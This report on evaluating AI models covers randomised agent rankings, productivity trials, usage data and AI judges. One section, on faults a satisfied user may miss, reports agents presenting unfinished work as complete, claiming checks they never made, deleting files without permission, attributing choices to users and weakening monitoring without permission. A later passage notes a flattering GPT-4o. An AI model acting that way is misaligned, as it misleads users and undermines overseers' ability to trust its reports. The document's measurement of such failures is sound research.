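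On the real Arena votes, the maximal lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the pooled votes had a single winner and no cycle at the top. Khalaf and colleagues then computed a robust lottery, which gives the best worst-case result across four language groups. It divided its weight among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, robust lotteries did better in the worst-served groups and slightly worse in the best-served ones. The four models make a reasonable list to try, though few people would want a website to pick their model at random.

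## Comparing models on long tasks done by agents

Someone choosing between two models can ask both to write the same letter, then compare the drafts. This doesn't work when an agent carries out a task that takes hours. If the treasurer asked two agents to open her spreadsheet, work out the forty charges, and write and email the letters, her neighbours would receive two letters for each charge.

### Why two runs are hard to compare

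She could avoid the duplicate emails by giving each agent a copy of her files and a mailbox that can't send anything, but the two runs would still soon diverge. One agent might ask which column of floor areas is current, while the other picks one without asking. She would answer the first and later correct the second, so the two would then have different instructions. In an ordinary Arena battle she could send both models the same follow-up, but here no single message would suit both agents. Her final choice would depend partly on how well she had steered each one.

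People commonly steer agents during a task. Arena studied sessions in its Agent Mode, where an agent writes files, runs commands and searches the web for a user. Most people began by handing over a whole job, then took back some control once they saw the first result. Some sessions run to hundreds of turns. Few people who need only one website or report want to go through such a session twice to compare two models, and those who agreed to would probably not be typical users or have typical tasks.

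Voters would also struggle to read all the code they were judging. In one week, Arena's agents wrote about 1,000 lines of code per coding session, so a voter comparing two agents would have to read about 2,000. Most voters would look at the finished pages and the agents' summaries instead, so a fault in a file they never opened could not affect their vote.

### One agent per session

Agent Arena, the ranking that Arena launched on 4 June 2026, gives each user only one agent. It assigns the agents at random and compares the groups of users, as in a clinical trial. Arena calls this method causal tracing.

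1. When a visitor starts a session, the site randomly picks the orchestrator, the main model that decides which tools to use. According to Arena's help page, the site doesn't reveal the model's name even after the visitor gives feedback.

2. The visitor works with the agent for as long as they like, while the site records their messages, the agent's tool calls and any errors.

3. Arena scores the session on several signals. The table shows the original five and what has happened to each since. Bash is the program in which the agent types its commands.

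| Signal in June 2026 | How Arena scored it | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The last approve or disapprove button the user pressed for the task | Renamed Task Completion |
| Praise against complaint | Whether explicit praise outnumbered explicit complaints | None |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | Now covers every turn Arena can judge |
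| Bash recovery | How many more commands the agent needed after an error, with a penalty for giving up | Now counts failures per command, as Bash Reliability |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that does not exist | Retired |

4. For each signal, Arena calculates a weighted mean outcome for each model and subtracts a baseline, which is normally the result expected if every model were equally likely to get the session. The difference is the model's effect.

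5. Arena averages the effects with equal weights. It called the result "net improvement".

Step 4 uses what statisticians call a self-normalised estimator. Let *Y*ᵢ be the outcome of session *i* on one signal, and let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the site would assign the model that session *i* received. Each session has the weight *w*ᵢ = 1/*p*ᵢ. With an equal-chance baseline, the standard form is

effect of model *m* = (Σ *w*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ over *m*'s sessions) − (Σ *w*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ over all sessions).

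In this invented example with three models and 400 sessions, the site assigns model A twice as often as B or C.

| Model | Chance | Sessions | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes | Weighted sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 200 | 100 | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| B | 25% | 100 | 70 | 4 | 280 | 400 |
| C | 25% | 100 | 60 | 4 | 240 | 400 |
| All | | 400 | 230 | | 720 | 1,200 |

The baseline is 720/1,200, or 60%. A's effect is 50% − 60% = −10 points, B's is +10 and C's is 0. Without the weights, the baseline would drop to 230/400, or 57.5%, only because the site used A more often.

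The weights matter more if a model's chance of being assigned a session changes over time. Suppose B gets 100 of 1,000 sessions in one week and succeeds in 80% of them. The next week, the tasks are harder, and B gets 500 of 1,000 sessions and succeeds in 60%. Its raw success rate is 63%, mostly because it received more sessions in the harder week. Weighting each session by 10 in the first week and 2 in the second counts the weeks equally and gives 70%. Arena also gives recent sessions more weight, so that the ranking reflects current models and tasks.

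The last step is to average the signals. The other effects in this table are invented too.

| Signal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Praise against complaint | +6 | −2 | −4 |
| Steerability | +8 | −4 | −4 |
| Bash recovery | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Tool hallucination | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | +0.8 | +0.4 | −1.2 |

Model A comes first even though its users confirmed success 20 points less often than B's.

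### The changes of autumn 2026

The original steerability score was seriously flawed because it counted only turns on which a user had corrected the agent. Suppose that in 100 turns, model A makes 10 mistakes and fixes 6 when told, while model B makes 40 and fixes 32. B would have scored 80% and A 60%, although B's users had to make four times as many corrections and ended up with twice as many unfixed mistakes. On 30 September, Arena changed the score to give models credit for getting things right the first time.

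The bash recovery metric had the same flaw, because a model that never made an error got no credit. Since 12 October, Arena has measured failures per command and used a language model to classify whether each failure was the agent's fault. The older rules sometimes counted an empty search result as an error.

On 18 November Arena revised the whole ranking and renamed it the Agent Arena Index, according to *Arena AI Release Notes*, Releasebot's copy of Arena's changelog. Arena retired the tool hallucination signal because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. In the invented example, removing this signal changes the averages to +1.0, +0.5 and −1.5 but not the order. Arena also added six narrower indexes, for agentic work, coding, chat, task outcomes, tool use and steering.

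The other main change was to measure scores against a fixed set of established models. Previously, adding a strong model lowered every other model's score. If a fourth model with an 80% success rate joined the three in the example, the baseline would rise from 60% to 65%, and B's effect would fall from +10 to +5 even though its performance hadn't changed. Arena's help page, updated the same day, still describes scores relative to the average model and the older steerability and bash rules, so the changelog is more reliable on these points.

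### What randomisation can and cannot fix

Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of users and tasks, apart from chance differences, and hiding a model's name keeps its reputation from affecting the feedback. Few other sources of data about real work have either advantage.

Arena's visitors are still not typical users. In one week around the launch, writing and debugging code made up 26% of Agent Mode tasks, and about a quarter of sessions used no tools. Many of the sessions were therefore closer to ordinary chat than to hours of delegated work. The accepted file types also limit the tasks. Visitors can upload a CSV file but not an Excel workbook, so the treasurer would have to convert her spreadsheet first.

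Randomisation also can't correct for users who leave without giving feedback. Suppose models A and B each receive 1,000 tasks and complete 600. Half of A's users press a feedback button whatever the result, so 60% of its recorded outcomes are successes. B is slow, and many users whose task is going badly give up waiting. Half of B's satisfied users press a button but only a fifth of the others do, which gives 300 approvals, 80 disapprovals and an apparent success rate of 79%. Two equally good models would appear 19 points apart, and collecting more sessions would not close the gap. Arena could help readers judge this risk by publishing the share of each model's tasks that end without a button press.

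Arena's system may also switch to a different model mid-session if a reply is likely to fail and break the session. This helps the user but complicates the comparison. If Arena still counts the session for the first model, that model gets credit for the second model's work, but if Arena drops the session, the results omit a likely failure by the first model.

Even complete feedback may not measure usefulness. The treasurer would have approved B's letter, and perhaps thanked the agent for it, two days before a neighbour found the mistake. Praise probably depends on an agent's manner as well as its work. Bash errors usually matter to the treasurer only if they waste time or money.

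There is no obvious reason to weight these signals equally. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), based on about 1.06 million sessions up to 22 November, shows how much the weights can matter. The table lists five of its 69 entries, with median cost and time.

| Model | Index | Task Completion | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,487 | 1,338 | $33.11 | 1 hour |
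| Claude Opus 5.5 (Max) | 1,380 | 1,334 | $8.60 | 26 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) | 1,329 | 1,346 | $8.38 | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,315 | 1,276 | $4.71 | 9 minutes |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,291 | 1,293 | $2.17 | 17 minutes |

Fable leads the index by 107 points but comes second on Task Completion, 8 points behind Sonnet. If the index is a plain average of the four signal scores, Fable must average about 1,537 on the other three. These scores give a programmer who mainly wants the job finished little reason to pay four times as much for Fable. A programmer who finds it exhausting to correct an agent might pay it, but should check the steerability score first, since Fable's lead on the index could come from making fewer bash errors.

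The index does not include cost, but Arena's cost figures are useful because they come from completed work. Arena found that some models with lower list prices cost more in practice because they took more steps per turn or users needed more turns to get what they wanted.

### Keeping the head-to-head vote

Direct comparison can still work for shorter computer tasks. Computer Agent Arena, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, used head-to-head votes to compare agents that operate computers. According to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, users of Coarena, a similar platform, can inspect both agents' steps, final answers and files before they choose A, B, a tie or "both bad", and they see the models' names only afterwards. Coarena also defines 57 measures of behaviour, including speed, cost and recovery from errors.

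This design needs less data because it holds the user and the task constant. Suppose model A succeeds on 65% of tasks and model B on 60%. Agent Arena would need about 1,470 sessions with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both models instead attempted the same tasks and mostly failed on the same ones, with A alone succeeding on 15% and B alone on 10%, about 780 tasks would be enough, though each would have to be done twice.

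Showing users every step also lets them notice when an agent reached the right answer recklessly. But this only works if someone reads the steps, which is less likely on longer jobs. A paired vote is probably the better test for a five-minute booking, while random assignment is more realistic for a day of programming with frequent corrections.

### Models and their harnesses

Agent Arena currently compares orchestrators inside Arena's own harness, but a programmer is more likely to use Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. In its *HarnessTax* experiment, published in September 2026, Arena tested 21 combinations of model and harness, using Claude Code, Codex CLI and a third coding agent, Pi. The choice of harness could change the cost significantly even when success rates were similar.

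Other tests have found the same pattern. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that changing the harness around the same model changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but the pass rate by at most 8 percentage points. For every pair of harnesses except the one with the largest gap, the difference in pass rates could have been due to chance. Each harness also had its own typical way of failing, which appeared with both models tested. OpenCode, for example, tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out.

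The Belgian research centre imec tested two open models on a set of 64 tasks in each of the three harnesses that Arena used. With Qwen3.8-27B, Claude Code used 445 million input tokens, about a third more than Codex's 330.5 million, and the model solved one more task. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code used two and a half times as many input tokens as Codex.

Harnesses can affect task success as well as cost. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) compared two configurations of one harness. One kept the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the model's context window filled up and intervened when work repeated or stalled. Task success differed between the two configurations, although the model was the same. The largest difference in *The Scaffold Effect*, 8 points, would be enough to reorder many benchmark rankings.

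Reasoning effort also affects scores. In the Coding Index, Claude Opus 5.5 on Max is 65 points ahead of the same model on High, while Opus on High is 24 points ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Arena's separate ranking for web development has listed some GPT models with "codex-harness" after their names, so readers know more about what voters tried.

Arena plans to randomise the harness and other components as well as the model, which would let it estimate a separate effect for each. Those effects would still be averages, which can hide how well a model works in a particular harness. Suppose model A succeeds on 80% of tasks in harness X and 50% in harness Y, while model B succeeds on 65% in both. The two models would have the same average effect, but someone who works in X should choose A. A company choosing a coding agent should therefore test the complete product it would buy, and record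 the cost as well as the number of tasks completed.

### Faults that a satisfied user may miss

Agent Arena's signals can reward an agent for hiding a failure. If an agent falsely says it has checked all forty charges and the user believes it, she may press "approve" and thank it. When Arena launched the ranking, it reported that agents usually cover every part of a request. When they fall short, it found, they typically leave one part incomplete and more rarely present unfinished work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing".

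The Arena Alignment Index, launched on 8 October 2026, measures such behaviour. For the first version, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions and counted three kinds of failure: acting beyond what the user asked for or allowed, attributing to the user something they did not say or choose, and claiming that an unfinished task was complete. Arena found that some agents deleted files without permission and others claimed to have made checks they never made. Newer generations generally did better.

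The first version relied on users to object, so it could miss failures they hadn't noticed. Since 17 November, language models from several companies have read each sampled session in full, including the tool calls and their results. Arena records a failure only if a majority of these judges agree. Measured failure rates generally rose, while the ranking stayed broadly the same.

Arena's new rules are strict. If a user asks whether a newsletter is scheduled and the agent schedules it, Arena counts an unauthorised action, because the user asked only for information. If a user says "continue" while two options are open and the agent then says the user chose the first, Arena counts a false attribution. If a user asks for everything to be included and the agent turns only seven of eight notes into slides, Arena counts a "deceptive completion", even if the agent never says "done". The last label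 suggests an intention to deceive, but the agent may have overlooked a note, and the user gets an incomplete presentation either way.

Rare failures are hard to count accurately, even with several judges. Suppose 2% of sessions contain a failure, and three judges each make independent mistakes on 10% of sessions. A majority vote would be wrong on 2.8% of sessions. In 1,000 sessions, it would flag about 19 of the 20 failures, but also about 27 harmless sessions. Arena's judges may be much more accurate than this, but their error rates matter a great deal when failures are so rare.

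*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges to examine 8,600 transcripts from a public dataset and the researchers' own coding work. The judges found severe overselling of success, such as hiding continuing errors or calling incomplete work finished, in 1.8% of sessions. In 1.9% of sessions in the public dataset, the agent had seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission. At a rate of 1.8%, someone who ran 100 independent sessions would have an 84% chance of at least one severe case of overselling. These figures don't support a fair comparison between models because the models weren't randomly assigned to users.

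The models that users rate highest are not always the ones that do best on the Alignment Index. In October, on the scale Arena then used, Claude Opus 5.5 on Max had the highest net improvement, 20.35% above the average model, compared with 13.72% for GPT-6.1 Sol. On the preliminary Alignment Index, several OpenAI models were near the top and Opus 5.5 came sixth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). The index covered 27 models, and Arena named Opus 5.5 among the highest-scoring. Arena keeps this index separate from the main ranking, so a reader who looks only at the main ranking will not see the failures that the Alignment Index measures.

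A quick look at an agent's work may not reveal them either. If three of the treasurer's forty charges are wrong and she checks five at random, she has a 34% chance of finding an error. Checking ten raises it to 59%. A spreadsheet formula that recalculates every charge from the current floor areas would find all three.

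## Whether the preferred model helps more and is used more

The treasurer liked model B's letter best, would have finished soonest with model C, and three months later was using model D for nearly everything. Trials that measure the work people finish with each model, and records of which models they keep using, can show whether the model real users prefer also differs from the one that helps them most and the one they use most.

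### Programmers' preferences and their speed

To compare models by results, researchers randomly assign people different models and measure what they get done. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) did this with programmers. The models it tested are obsolete, but the experiment is still useful because it recorded preferences as well as speed. None of the twelve earlier studies it lists had compared more than one model.

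The 243 participants, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could in an online editor. Each participant had either no AI help, one model that suggested code as they typed, or one model they could chat with. The models could not see the task descriptions, so participants had to convey what they wanted. A solution counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

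People without AI took 400 seconds per task on average. For each of three models, the table shows the change in that time, the share of typed-code suggestions that people accepted, and how helpful they rated the model afterwards.

| Model | Time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds longer | 9% | 4.2 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds shorter | 5% | 3.3 |
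| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds shorter | 15% | 5.1 |

CodeLlama 34B saved people about a minute per task, but they accepted its suggestions least often and rated it lowest. Many complained that its suggestions ignored the context of their code. Its chat replies also took about ten seconds, twice as long as the other models'.

Mozannar and colleagues conclude that preferences do not correlate with performance, but they tested too few models to establish this. GPT-3.5 came first on all three measures. The difference in acceptance between the two CodeLlama models could be due to chance, and so could the larger one's advantage over no AI. Among people who used chat, though, those with the larger CodeLlama were 23% faster than those with the smaller one, with a 95% interval from 3% to 39%. This is one fairly convincing case of a model that people undervalued. Participants did not compare two answers side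 by side, so a blind vote might have gone differently.

Benchmark scores ranked the models roughly in order of how much they helped users, but the differences in scores were larger than the differences in help. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, but its users finished tasks only 8% faster, and that difference could be due to chance. The researchers added GPT-4o later, without random assignment. People rated it slightly more helpful than GPT-3.5 but did not finish significantly faster with it.

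Two later experiments, ChatBench and the 2026 test of misleading model descriptions, also assigned people to different models and measured the outcome, but both used short tasks that the researchers had set.

Trials like these need many more people than researchers usually recruit. Task times in RealHumanEval had a standard deviation of 153 seconds. If participants' averages vary that much, a trial needs about 920 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 20-second difference. RealHumanEval had about 30 in each group. Two good frontier models could easily differ by less than 20 seconds on tasks like these, so even a trial thirty times larger might not detect the difference.

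### Believing that AI saved time

Asking people how much a model helped them would be much cheaper than measuring it, but their answers can be wrong. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers misjudged even whether AI had sped up or slowed down their work.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their own project for five years on average. They supplied 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, its use was optional, and they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

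The researchers defined the effect as

(average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers a 38% cut.

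The developers recorded their own time on each task, so they knew roughly how long the work had taken, but they could not observe how long the same task would have taken under the other condition. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, a developer who believes that AI saved 20% must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had only 16 developers, but the gap between what they believed and what was measured is large even at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They warn against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere.

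The trial compared AI with no AI, so it does not show that people misjudge which of two models helps them more. If they overestimated every model's help by the same amount, they would still rank the models correctly. But they could overestimate one model's help more because it makes work feel easier, even if it saves no more time than the other.

The 19% slowdown no longer applies to current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers spent 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers spent 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

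METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because developers now avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably also put people off.

In an invented example, AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of 100 equally long tasks and 50% on the other 40, an average saving of 23%. If developers keep 30 of those 40 tasks out of the experiment, it measures an average saving of only 11%. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of how much faster. The models at the top of Arena's November ranking came out even later.

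Surveys avoid this problem but bring back the first one. In spring 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster they worked with AI and, separately, how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the medians on the three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. Gains in speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, but the project may not need one.

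Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked into the claims of seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply.

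### More code than software

Records of finished work don't depend on anyone's memory, but how much AI appears to help depends on which stage of the work researchers measure. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public GitHub activity of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's records of AI use. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier.

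Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits (saved changes to a project). They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases (numbered versions that users install). For interactive agents alone, the increases were 741% in lines of code, 65% in pull requests (changes submitted for review) and 20% in releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines AI's output with human effort, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for that effort. In the simplest version, with one stage and equal weights,

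output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the amount of code and *H* is human effort, both starting at 1. If *X* rises to 2.8, a 180% increase, and *H* stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The same formula suggests that if model A raises a programmer's code output by 140% and model B raises it by 180%, finished output rises by 23% with A and 24% with B. A model whose code needs less review could help much more than either, even if it writes more slowly. The formula's equal weights are only an illustration, and the full model behind it has several stages.

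The number of new apps in four app marketplaces generally rose after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them.

The developers chose when to adopt AI, and some may have done so just as a busy period began. The researchers reduced this problem by matching developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They had little data on private projects, so they would miss a program that saves a company's staff hours every week but is never released publicly.

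### What people keep using

Which models people use also shows which ones they value, because they have to live with the consequences of a bad choice. But every way of measuring use can be misleading.

| Measure | What it can reveal | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | Which models people choose over the alternatives | A low price, a default setting or an employer's contract can win use that quality would not. Rate limits push people elsewhere, and curiosity lifts new models briefly. |
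| Token count | How much work people give a model | Wordy models use more tokens for the same job. Free access and defaults inflate the count, while rate limits cap it. |
| Retention | Whether a model stays good enough after the first trial | Habit, defaults and contracts keep dissatisfied users. A price rise or a tight rate limit drives satisfied ones away, and curious newcomers soon leave. |
| Switching | Which models people treat as substitutes | Price cuts and new releases prompt people to switch, while habit, contracts and stored conversations hold them back. |

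Suppose model A writes the treasurer's letter in 2,000 tokens and model B uses 6,000, most of them for reasoning she never reads. If each model writes 1,000 such letters, B accounts for 75% of the tokens even though it wrote only half the letters. Counting customers or completed jobs would avoid this distortion, but outsiders can rarely see either number.

Researchers can see token usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers send requests to hundreds of models through a single connection. Switching models there is technically easy, so usage should reflect quality and price more closely than it does for a chatbot with an annual contract. But OpenRouter's customers are mainly developers and the users of their apps, much of the usage is programming and role-play, and the data exclude the millions of people who use ChatGPT directly.

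*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) tracked three model releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. People adopted each new model quickly, and the initial rise in use levelled off within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly displaced its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Use of Gemini 2.0 Flash grew with no obvious drop in the use of similar models, so the growth seems to have come from new work. A new model can therefore gain a large share without users switching from a rival.

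Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew quickly, but developers could at first use a free version with a limit on requests. The free version would have attracted people who wouldn't have paid, while the limit kept others from using it as much as they wanted. The early token counts therefore don't measure how many people would have preferred the model at its normal price.

Programmers on OpenRouter continued to use Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Claude cost $3 per million input tokens against Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark against Gemini's 72.9%. They may have noticed a quality that the benchmark didn't measure. Fradkin suggests "vibes" as one possible explanation, along with branding and better integration with coding tools. Usage data alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. A blind comparison with the same tools would remove the influence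 of the brand. If programmers no longer preferred Claude under those conditions, its quality would be a less likely reason for the extra use.

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that extends this work through 2025, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use there, and none of them had existed in February. People who can easily switch models do so when a better or cheaper one appears.

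Azure's business customers were less inclined to use different models. In any month, more than half used only one. Most of the others put over 90% of their use into one model, which the researchers interpreted as trying out alternatives rather than matching models to tasks. Loyalty to a good model is hard to distinguish from a lack of choice in these data, because OpenAI's were the only widely used models that Azure offered at the time. A customer that preferred Claude, for example, could not have used it through Azure.

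Retention is also hard to interpret without a comparison. If 40% of a model's first users are still there five months later, they may have stayed because it suits their work, or because they built software around it and have no time to switch. Those without time to switch would stay even if a better model came out. People who try a model in its first week also differ from those who arrive six months later, so differences in retention between early and later users do not measure a change in the model.

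Switching costs can be personal too. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (October 2026) mentions accumulated conversations and personalisation, which people cannot easily take to another provider. But these costs have limits. Closed models, which outsiders cannot download and run, had roughly 60% to 75% of OpenRouter's tokens for most of 2025. By July 2026, according to the same paper, closed models from the four leading US laboratories had only 23%. The two figures count slightly different groups, but that difference probably doesn't explain so large a fall. Use of the laboratories' models was still rising, but much of the growth went to other models, so the laboratories' lower share is not evidence that customers left or liked their models less.

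### Why a flat line does not mean that quality is ignored

The Stochastic Parrot's *Does a model's benchmark score predict how much it's actually used?* (2026) found no tendency for higher-scoring models to get more use. Such a pattern would be expected if people chose models for their quality. The site, which runs its analyses by machine, compared 26 models' scores on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score from the company Artificial Analysis, with the tokens they processed on OpenRouter from 3 October to 1 November.

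The most used model, GLM-5.3-Flash, processed 55.1 trillion tokens and scored 27.8 on the index. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 58.4, and processed 26.9 trillion. Across all 26 models, a score ten points higher was associated with 14% fewer tokens. The published slope, interval and *p*-value agree with one another, but this only checks the arithmetic. The result is tentative until someone repeats the analysis from OpenRouter's records.

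Even if the data are right, 26 models are too few to rule out a sizeable effect. The 95% interval for ten extra points runs from half as many tokens to 49% more. After adjusting for price, ten extra points are associated with 25% more tokens, but the interval runs from less than half as many to more than three times as many, which is consistent with a strong preference for quality.

Price can also hide customers' preference for better models, because better models usually cost more. In their market study, Demirer and colleagues compared open models without adjusting for quality and found that a 1% higher price went with 0.55% fewer tokens. When they compared suppliers of the same model, the figure was about 1.1%. The first comparison understated customers' sensitivity to price by about half because the more expensive models were also better. By the same logic, use may show no relationship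 with quality even when customers care about it a good deal.

The choice of models flattens the regression line further. The regression could include only models that had reached OpenRouter's daily top 50, and a weak model usually gets there because it has some other advantage, such as a low price. In a hypothetical market with three models, a good but expensive model and a weak but cheap one each process 4 trillion tokens, while a weak and expensive one processes 1 trillion. The good model processes 4 trillion tokens, compared with an average of 2.5 trillion for the weak ones. If the weak and expensive model never reaches the top 50, it is excluded, and the difference between good and weak models disappears.

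Counting tokens also gives a cheap job as much weight as an important one. If Claude Opus 5.5 costs ten times as much per token as GLM-5.3-Flash, customers spent almost five times as much on Claude while using about half as many tokens. A company might sort a million support messages with the cheap model and save the expensive one for its hardest code. In the market study, programmers used models with an average score of 0.51 on the intelligence scale of the time, and people translating text used models averaging 0.32. The translators had probably found that a cheaper model was good enough.

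The regression used a benchmark in place of Arena's scores, which the site couldn't get in bulk, so it doesn't show whether the models that win blind votes are used more. Testing that would require tracking the same models' prices, votes and use over time, ideally through price changes unrelated to quality.

### Randomised tests on live users

A company that runs a chatbot or coding tool can avoid many of these problems by assigning each customer a model at random. Price, brand and app are then the same for everyone, so any difference between the groups comes from the model or from chance.

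Suppose a company wants to replace model A with model B in its coding tool. It gives a random half of its accounts model B without announcing the change and leaves the rest with A. Each account keeps its model for the whole test, because if someone used both, the company couldn't tell which one led them to return. Colleagues who edit the same code should get the same model, or people using one model will have to fix mistakes made with the other. The company chooses its measures before it looks at any results, and counts everyone it assigned, including people who leave. If it counted only those who stayed, losing its unhappiest users would make a model look better.

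Four weeks is a more sensible length for a test than four days. Use of the new models Fradkin studied took a few weeks to settle, and a similar burst of curiosity could affect a test if users notice a change. A longer test also gives slow failures time to appear.

Small differences require very large tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change in retention from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the 5% level, each group needs about

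*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

accounts. A rise from 40% to 41% needs about 38,000 in each group. A popular product can manage that, but a university laboratory can't.

Retention reflects the whole experience, including speed and mistakes that users discover late. But it changes slowly, and someone with a yearly subscription may stay through months of poor answers. Coding tools can record whether people keep the code a model wrote, which is a better sign of usefulness than whether they accepted it. Mozannar and colleagues checked whether accepted suggestions were still in people's code after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. People accepted suggestions from CodeLlama 34B least often, but those they accepted survived more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama. Survival rates therefore matched how fast people worked better than acceptance rates did. However, people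 may have accepted only the larger model's best suggestions, and a minute is too short to discover most bugs.

A return to an earlier task is harder to interpret, because a programmer who reopens yesterday's conversation may be building on good work or repairing bad work. To tell which, the company would have to look at what the programmer does next, such as whether they undo the earlier changes.

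Engagement, or how much people use the product, can rise because the model has become worse. Suppose each group of users brings 1,000 tasks. Model A needs three messages per task and completes 900, while model B needs five and completes 800. B's users send 67% more messages but complete fewer tasks. If the company charges by the token, B may bring in more money until customers notice. A model can also hold people's attention by being pleasant, as OpenAI found when its flattering version of GPT-4o did well in a small live test.

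Field studies of coding tools have often used measures with a similar weakness. Becker and colleagues cite studies that found increases of 14% to 51% in lines of code, commits or pull requests. All three can rise when AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or when people split the same work into smaller pieces. The largest study that Mozannar and colleagues list, a field experiment with 1,974 participants, tested only one model, so it provides little evidence about which of two models a programmer should choose.

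A company can guard against being misled by engagement if it also measures results. It could wait a week after a task, so that users have time to discover mistakes, and then ask a random sample from both groups whether they had to redo any of the work.

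## Using AI judges in place of users

Asking people which answer they prefer, or whether they had to redo the work, takes time and money. Some tasks are also too private for strangers to read: a company can't post its customers' complaints on Arena to see which model answers them best. An AI judge can compare the answers without another person reading them, although the text still goes to the judge's provider unless the company runs the judge itself. AI judges are also cheap. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five models as judges, and the set-up with the highest agreement cost about a tenth of a cent per judgment. At that price, the 19,000 votes needed to detect the 7-point gap between Arena's top two models in November would cost about $19.

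The simplest method is to give a language model the request and both answers and ask which is better, as Itzhak and colleagues did for their made-up users. The alternative is to train a model on people's past votes to predict new ones. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, tried both and found that a small model trained on human preferences matched people's choices better than the majority vote of eight judges given only instructions.

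### Predicting votes with AutoEval

Arena (2026) introduced AutoEval on 30 July to give new models a score while they wait for human votes. It uses a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a single number. Arena trained the reward model on millions of votes, so that answers people preferred tend to get higher numbers. If two answers score *s*ₐ and *s*ᵦ, the predicted chance that a voter prefers the first is

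P = e^(*s*ₐ) / (e^(*s*ₐ) + e^(*s*ᵦ)).

A difference of 0.5 gives 62%. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, but with a strength for each answer instead of each model. Arena then calculates a new model's score in four steps.

1. It samples real prompts from live comparisons, each with the two answers that voters saw.

2. The new model answers the same prompt, and its answer replaces one of the originals.

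3. The reward model scores both answers and casts a fractional vote, such as 0.62 for one and 0.38 for the other.

4. Arena combines these votes with human votes on the other models and fits the scores as usual.

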